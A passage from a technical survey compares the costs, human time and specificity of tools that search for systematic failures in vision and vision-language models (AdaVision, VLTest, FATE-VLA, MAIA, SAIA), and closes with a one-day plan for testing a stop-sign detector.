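One way to measure specificity is to count the conditions in the final description. PromptAttack's "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" has four (view, size, colour and background). But a condition should count only if it raises the failure rate on new tests. One of Domino's captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", is quite specific, but Gao and colleagues found that ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it, so the caption had left out whatever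 caused the original errors.

Cost also has four parts: human minutes, calls to the target model, computing and fees, and set-up. Combining them into a single number requires putting a price on each. The resources needed for a call also vary enormously. Running a small classifier on one image takes a fraction of a second, while each FATE-VLA test requires a simulated robot to make a full attempt at picking something up. Kanwal and colleagues used a simulator because a real robot would have been too expensive and risky, and someone would have had to reset the scene after every attempt.

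### The systems side by side

A dash in the table means that the paper's main text gives no number. The trained questioner is the one Jain and colleagues built, and a seed is an input that VLTest starts from.

| | AdaVision | VLTest | FATE-VLA | Trained questioner | MAIA | SAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | As many as the user makes | None | Retrains after each scene | Throughout training | Until the agent is satisfied | Usually 2–4 rounds, at most 10 |
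| Final result | A phrase | Failing image–text pairs | Failing scenes | Failing questions, grouped by skill | A sentence | A sentence |
| Changes one thing at a time | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combined conditions | If the user notices them | Image with text | Object with position and angle, but unstated | Several skills per question, not separated | 0 of 10 planted pairs (MAIA-style agent) | 5 of 10 planted pairs |
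| Human time during the search | 15–20 min per round | None | None | None | Supervision, time – | None |
| Calls to the target model | – | 2,000 per seed | 200 scenes per run | – | – | 20 per check, others – |
| Computing and fees | – | Two graphics cards, time – | – | – | – | $0.60–1.20 and 20–80 min on one card |
| Set-up | 15 min of training per user, an image index | Inputs with known answers | A simulator | 1,000 images, new training for each target | Target's scores on 50,000 images | Target's scores on ImageNet |

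Much of the data for this comparison is unreported, as the dashes show. A fee is published only for SAIA, and the time people spent is published only for AdaVision. Nobody reports how long it takes to install any of these systems and connect a new target model, which could easily take longer than the first search.

The number of revisions means little without the other rows. FATE-VLA retrains its predictor up to 200 times in a run but produces no explicit hypothesis. SAIA runs only a few rounds, but each includes several experiments and ends with a sentence that a person can check.

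Human experts who used MAIA's tools to describe neurons needed a median of 7 interactions per neuron and up to 39, which gives a rough guide to how many steps an investigation takes. A low cap on an agent's rounds will therefore save little on easy cases and cut short the hard ones, where depth probably matters most.

### What a failure costs when a person steers

In the user study by Gao and colleagues, 24 people had 20 minutes with the full version of AdaVision, and 16 had 15 minutes:

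$$24 \times 20 + 16 \times 15 = 720 \text{ minutes} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

Of these 40 people, 28 found at least one systematic failure and 12 found two or more, so together they found at least 28 + 12 = 40 failures in 12 hours, or at most 18 minutes per failure. With the reduced version, people found at least 16 + 1 = 17 failures, also in 12 hours, or at most about 42 minutes per failure.

The 40 weaknesses probably include repeats, because several people tested the same subject. If every weakness was found twice, each distinct one took up to 36 minutes. New users also needed a five-minute video and ten minutes of practice. This training adds 10 hours in total and raises the time per weakness, counting repeats, from 18 to 33 minutes, though a regular user would need it only once.

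Participants received a $25 gift card for the hour-long session, so 18 minutes of their time cost $7.50. The same 18 minutes would cost $30 for an engineer whose time costs a company $100 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of confirming the failure. To measure a topic's failure rate, Gao and colleagues marked 50 new images that fitted the topic. At an assumed five seconds per image, this would take about four minutes, plus the time to skip images that didn't fit.

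Relying on a single user is risky, since 30% of users found nothing. If each person has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three people succeeds is 97% ($1 - 0.3^3$). The real chance is probably lower, because some combinations of model and subject may have no weakness that anyone could find in 20 minutes, and then all three would fail.

### What the automated searches cost

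VLTest allows 1,000 calls with one change and 1,000 with both changes for each seed and target model. Duan and colleagues report one confirmed joint failure per 7.6 calls with both changes. Including the single-change calls, the main experiment used 600 × 2,000 = 1.2 million calls to find 85,390 joint failures, or one per 14 calls.

This still leaves out the judge. Each apparent failure required at least two calls to the judge, so the 148,314 apparent failures required at least 296,628 calls, or about one for every four calls to the target models. The judge is far larger than the four target models in that experiment, so it may well have used most of the computing. Duan and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with two RTX 6000 Ada graphics cards but give no running time.

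Duan and colleagues used a much smaller budget for the commercial models, with 50 single-change calls and 50 joint calls per seed, and still found about 6 to 10 joint failures per seed. At an assumed tenth of a cent per call, those 100 calls would cost ten cents. Confirming failures takes more calls because the commercial models don't always give the same answer twice. They repeated each relevant input five times, which can add 20 calls for one joint failure.

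FATE-VLA ran 200 scenes per search. On GR00T-N1.6, it needed about 1.5 scenes to find each failure, compared with 2.8 for random testing. Its lead over random testing was clear within the first 50 scenes on every model except OpenVLA, which fails almost everywhere. A tester with a slow simulator could therefore stop early and still benefit.

These searches find failing tests much faster than people do. AdaVision's users needed 8 or 10 failing images for each systematic failure, so they found at least 320 failing images in 12 hours, or at least one every two and a quarter minutes on average. If a call takes one second, VLTest finds a joint failure every 14 seconds with nobody present (again leaving out the judge). But a person still has to work out what the failures have in common. Reading all 85,390 failures at one a minute would take 1,423 hours, or about 36 working weeks. In practice a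 developer would read a sample, and the time needed per systematic failure would depend mostly on that reading, which no study has timed.

### When training a questioner pays off

The main text of the paper by Jain and colleagues gives no training time or fee, but the design allows a rough count of calls. The questioner writes two questions for each of 1,000 photographs. If the training algorithm compares eight outputs per photograph (an assumption), one pass through the photographs requires

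$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 8 = 16{,}000$$

answers from the target model. The verifier, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, checks each question's validity and each answer separately, so it makes up to 32,000 judgements.

ConMe needs no training, so it makes a useful comparison. Multiplying the share of valid questions by the failure rate gives the number of failures per question asked:

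| Method | Valid questions | Failure rate | Failures per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questioner | 83.44% | 47.58% | 0.397 |
| ConMe | 76.63% | 39.89% | 0.306 |

With the 16,000 questions used for training, ConMe would have found about 4,900 failures. The trained questioner finds 0.091 more failures per question than ConMe, so it would need about 54,000 questions to make up that difference. This estimate is biased against training, because the questioner also finds failures while it trains, and ConMe needs two turns to write its questions. Still, it suggests that training makes little sense for a quick check of one model. Training makes more sense for a team that will keep testing the same model or wants the wider range of skills.

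More set-up doesn't necessarily increase breadth. When Jain and colleagues first fine-tuned the questioner on existing collections of hard questions, the failure rate rose to 50.73%, but the number of skills fell from 126 to 109.

### What an agent's run costs

According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, ten rounds of the SAIA agent cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. That averages $0.30 a round, so the usual two to four rounds would cost $0.60 to $1.20 and take 20 to 80 minutes. They probably cost less than this, because the agent has less history to reread in early rounds. It is unclear whether the $3 includes the graphics card. If not, renting one at an assumed $0.50 an hour would add at most $0.67 for those two to four rounds.

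These figures are for one object and one target model. Running SAIA once on each of its 130 benchmark models would cost $78 to $156 and take 43 to 173 hours on one GPU. Running time is therefore a bigger obstacle than fees for anyone examining every class of a large classifier.

The card also needs a fairly large memory. An average experiment uses about 20 GB, roughly 10 GB each for the image generator and the image editor. A tester with a smaller card could generate images with DALL-E 3, a paid service that SAIA also supports, but the fees would rise.

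MAIA and SAIA need the target model's scores on a whole image collection before they can retrieve the highest-scoring real images. A classifier scores all its classes in a single pass, so the tester needs to score the collection only once per model.

SAIA's published fees are from 2025 and are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. A newer model could cost less if its prices are lower, or more if it reasons longer before each experiment. Even at ten times the published fees, a usual run would cost $6 to $12, the same as 14 to 29 minutes of an AdaVision participant's time. The ranking by cost is unlikely to change much for anyone who pays an engineer's salary. A stronger model could matter more for depth, by choosing better experiments or needing fewer rounds. Running it on one or two objects whose answers the tester already knows would show both its cost and its quality.

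### What each controller does best

People are best at deciding what matters, because they can do it without a written rule. This makes them most useful at the start, when nobody has defined a failure yet, and in specialised fields where a general-purpose model may misread the images.

Jain and colleagues argue that people tire, which seems likely, but AdaVision's rounds were too short to measure it. People also differ a lot in how many failures they find, which makes tools like AdaVision hard to study. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe people as "human-entangled-in-the-loop" when their responses become part of the method. This makes it hard to reproduce results or isolate the effect of one variable. They were writing about people who question a language model to understand it, but the point applies to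 AdaVision too.

Improving a tool like this is also expensive, because every new version needs new participants. Testing all eight combinations of AdaVision's three features, with 40 people for every two versions as in the original study, would take 160 sessions and $4,000 in gift cards.

Automated searches cover the most conditions for the money. PromptAttack's 1,230 combinations for a single class are far more than a person or an agent would get through. The same images can also be used to test any number of classifiers, whereas SAIA has to start again for each one. Automated searches are the best choice for long lists of known conditions and for checks that a team repeats after every update. However, they don't follow up on the failures they find. FATE-VLA can move towards scenes that fail, but it can't identify the shadow of the robot's hand on the sponge as a possible cause and test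 it.

An agent can do that for about a dollar a run, which makes it a cheap way to investigate a surprising result. But SAIA's poorer results on reliances that reverse a stereotype suggest that an agent inherits the assumptions of the model it runs on. SAIA's developers have some evidence that the range of its hypotheses isn't too narrow. They embedded all the hypotheses from each run with CLIP and found an average similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 for the correct descriptions of all 130 benchmark models. SAIA's hypotheses about one object were therefore more varied than a set of descriptions covering many objects.

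That is only partly reassuring, because varied hypotheses can still all miss the right one. Running a second agent on a model from another company would be a better safeguard, and would cost only another dollar or so. Disagreement between the two would be stronger evidence than agreement, and would give the tester something worth checking.

### A fair comparison

None of the studies in the table tests a person, an automated search and an agent on the same target model with the same budget. The closest comparisons are partial. MAIA's developers compared it with human experts only at describing neurons, and didn't report how long the experts took. Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, which isn't a hypothesis-and-test loop.

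SAIA's benchmark would make it fairly easy to compare people, automated search and agents properly, because the right answers are known. Thirty of its models would be enough for a start. People could have an hour for each model, with the same image tools as the agent. An automated search could work through a list of settings, colours, materials, ages and genders. At $25 an hour, the people would cost $750, while SAIA would cost $18 to $36.

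Someone who hadn't seen the benchmark should write the list for the automated search, because a search that used the benchmark's own 18 types of reliance could hardly fail to find the planted one. The test should also include some models without a planted reliance, to measure false alarms.

### A plan for one day

Suppose a team wants to know where its stop-sign detector fails. The detector normally misses 10% of signs. The team has six hours of one engineer's time, one 24 GB graphics card for 24 hours, $20 for fees and a million dashcam images. The tools are already installed.

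| Step | Engineer | Card | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule for a failure and a table of conditions | 45 min | – | – |
| Index the dashcam images | – | 3.5 h | – |
| Test 125 combinations of conditions on 16 generated images each | – | 2.8 h | – |
| Look through the ten worst combinations | 30 min | – | – |
| Practise with an AdaVision-style tool, then search for two 20-minute rounds | 55 min | – | – |
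| Run an agent on each of five leads and read its results | 50 min | 1.7–6.7 h (at most 16.7 h) | $3–6 (at most $15) |
| Test the five hypotheses on 400 fresh photographs | 135 min | – | – |
| Total | 5 h 15 min | At most 23 h | At most $15 |

The indexing time assumes a card as fast as those Fondant used for its index. The 125 combinations include every possible set of values for any three of the six conditions, each of which has five values. The 2,000 images take 2.8 hours at an assumed five seconds each. The engineer's time for the fresh tests assumes 20 seconds per photograph. The engineer's other times are guesses, except those for the AdaVision rounds and practice.

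The automated search goes first because it can run overnight. In the morning, the engineer looks at the worst combinations, discards any that would never occur on a road or whose pictures don't match the prompt, and keeps three. The AdaVision-style search then uses real images to look for anything missing from the table. At 18 minutes per failure, 40 minutes should produce about two more leads.

The agents come next because each of them needs a narrow question. SAIA normally starts with only the name of an object, but here the engineer would give it the lead as its first hypothesis. If the lead is "snowy signs at dusk", the agent should test snow alone, dusk alone, both and neither, and it should count missed signs as well as compare scores. The maximum in the table allows for all five agents using ten rounds, so a difficult case can't exceed the budget.

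In the final step, the engineer collects 40 new photographs that fit each hypothesis and 40 similar ones without the suspected condition. When testing five hypotheses, the engineer should accept a hypothesis only if the detector misses the sign in at least ten of the 40 photographs that fit it. The other 40 help show whether the condition itself causes the misses. This step takes over 40% of the engineer's time, which makes it tempting to cut.

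The engineer would do better to cut the number of leads. With only three hours, they could do one AdaVision round, follow up two leads and still test each on 80 fresh photographs.
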